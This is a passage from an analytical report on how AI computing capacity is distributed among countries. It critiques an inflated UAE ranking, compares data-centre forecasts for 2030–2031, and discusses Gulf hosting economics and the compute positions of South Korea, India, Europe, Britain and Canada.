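The full Abu Dhabi campus accounts for 20 million of the Emirati total. Epoch AI lists it as planned for 2030 and calls its figure a very rough estimate based on the stated power capacity. The ranking also counts part of the campus twice, because the company added Stargate UAE to the 5 GW campus that already includes it and credited the country with 6.4 GW.

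Simple checks show that the UAE could not have had the 23 million H100-equivalents listed in the ranking for 2025. China had about two million at the end of that year, roughly a tenth of the world's total, so the whole world had about 20 million. The ranking also lists only 188,000 chips for the UAE, so each would have to be as fast as 123 H100s, while a GB200 is about as fast as two and a half.

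This kind of ranking favours countries that announce large projects over those that build them without publicity. The ranking's American total, 39.7 million H100-equivalents, is about twice what the whole world had. That total is hard to explain without a rumoured Meta campus of 20 million H100-equivalents, which Epoch AI's database includes but labels unlikely. The ranking gives China 400,000 H100-equivalents, about a fifth of Epoch AI's later estimate, because so few Chinese sites and plans are public.

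Plans are still useful evidence if analysts discount them. Xie and colleagues discount each project according to how far along it is, and estimate that the world will have 48.5 GW of AI data centres in 2030. The United States would have 35.3 GW, China 2.5 GW and Britain, in third place, 1.4 GW. The UAE must therefore have less than 1.4 GW in this forecast, despite its 5 GW campus. Europe 2031 makes more generous assumptions and expects about 370 GW worldwide by 2031. That total is almost eight times as large, but the American share is similar, at a little under 70 percent compared with 73 percent in the first forecast. Analysts can be fairly confident that the United States will stay far ahead, but much less confident about which country will be third.

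### What a host country gains

Foreign customers will use much of the Gulf's compute. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reports that 50 MW of the Saudi AI company's new capacity is for an unnamed American customer. EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) reports that the full expansion would involve about 27,000 chips, with deployment starting in late 2026. In 2025 Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin, said only about 1 percent of its customers were in Saudi Arabia, according to Particle.news' *Saudi AI Firm Humain Says Capacity Is Sold Out*. Amazon's *AWS and HUMAIN expand partnership with NVIDIA AI infrastructure* (2025) describes plans for up to 150,000 AI chips in Riyadh to serve customers worldwide.

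Hosting can be good business. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, describes AI services as a future export for the UAE, much as oil is now. But the profit from AI services goes to the companies that sell them, and the income from hosting depends on who owns the chips. Servers and networking account for $5.8 billion of the $8.5 billion that a typical 1 GW site costs each year. If a foreign company owns those, the host country's businesses can earn at most the remaining $2.7 billion by supplying the building, electricity and staff. In practice they will earn less, because they import much of the power and cooling equipment.

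A host government can also ask for a share of the computing, and would gain much more from the site that way than by collecting only rent and taxes. If its contract reserved a tenth of a 1 GW site for local researchers and companies, they would have about 50,000 GB200s, equal to around 125,000 H100s. That is more than 20 times what Britain's researchers have in Isambard-AI, and the government would not have had to buy the chips.

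Europe 2031 argues that foreign companies and governments would hesitate to cut off a continent that owns a meaningful share of the world's compute. That may be true of places that own their compute, but it is less convincing for the Gulf, where Washington decides how many chips arrive and American companies supply most of the models. The UAE has its own AI company, G42, but the parts of its AI industry that are hardest to replace are American. When Anthropic suspended two models in June 2026, servers in the UAE would not have kept them running.

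The Gulf states have risen as hosts and investors, but not yet as developers of frontier models. If the conditions attached to their chips hold, they have gained access to the American AI industry by giving up some freedom to deal with China's.

### Countries with one strong input

South Korea came third in the count of notable models, and its memory chips are essential to nearly every AI data centre. Its own computing capacity is harder to assess. Phillips-Robins and colleagues found no major publicly known AI cluster in operation there in June 2026. However, Xie and colleagues find that the United States, China and South Korea together used 45.5 TWh for AI in 2024, of which the United States used 38 TWh and the other two a combined 7.5 TWh. The two findings are compatible if South Korea's AI work is spread over ordinary data centres, which Xie and colleagues include when their power and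 cooling suggest AI use. A planned 3 GW site would give South Korea a major cluster, but its backers put the cost at up to $35 billion. The buildings alone would cost more than that at American prices, so the budget probably leaves out the chips.

Japan has few AI chips, even though its companies supply much of the equipment and material that chip factories need and it has long experience with robots and supercomputers. The Noetra venture's planned cluster of 27,500 chips would draw about 55 MW, roughly a quarter of the power for Stargate UAE's first phase.

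India is the clearest example of a country with many AI researchers but little computing power. Only the United States has more AI authors and inventors in Stanford HAI's data, but the five-year budget of India's national AI programme would buy about 3 percent of a 1 GW site. The conglomerate Reliance plans a site of that size in Gujarat, which, if built on time, would add more AI computing power than the entire government programme. Epoch AI estimates that the site could hold 450,000 Nvidia chips when it opens in 2027.

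France and Germany both had strong public supercomputers before 2019, but neither has much of today's AI compute. Europe 2031 projects that Europe will have almost 21 GW of capacity in 2031, with 37 percent of it in France and 9 percent in Germany. The projection assumes that companies build most of what they have announced. France also has Mistral, a developer with no German counterpart of similar standing.

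### Growing and falling behind

In absolute terms, British researchers have far more computing power than they did when Britain ranked second in the world for talent. Isambard-AI, which opened in Bristol in 2025, could repeat the training of AlphaGo Zero, the largest training run in OpenAI's 2018 analysis, in about a day. DeepMind needed Google's chips for that run. But Isambard-AI would need about nine years to repeat the training of Grok 4.

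The same thing can happen to any country whose computing grows more slowly than the world's. If a country doubles its purchases of AI compute every year for five years while world sales grow 2.5-fold a year, it will buy 32 times as much as at the start, but its share of world purchases will have fallen by two-thirds.

Whether a country's falling share matters depends on what it wants to do. A hospital that reads scans with a small model benefits from the country's additional chips regardless of how many Texas has, but a company trying to build the most advanced models is competing with whoever has the most. Rank is a poor guide in either case. Xie and colleagues project that Britain will be third in the world for AI data centres in 2030, only one place below its position in the 2018 talent count, but with one twenty-fifth of American capacity. A single large campus could decide third place,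 so several countries could hold it in turn without getting any closer to the United States.

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) uses a fixed standard instead of a rank. It counts a country as hosting a frontier developer if a company based there has trained a model with at least 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's AI safety law. France and Canada fall just outside the group because France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere train general-purpose models with less compute.

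Canada's 300 MW of data-centre capacity could power about 210,000 H100s. At a third of its rated speed, one H100 would take 10,000 years to do 10^26 operations, so 210,000 working on one model would take under three weeks. By this standard, Canada has more than enough capacity to train a frontier model, but that capacity is spread over many sites and other customers, some of them foreign, are using it. At $2 an hour per chip, the training run would cost about $175 million, nearly 50 times the largest annual computing bill that Canada's access fund will help a company pay.
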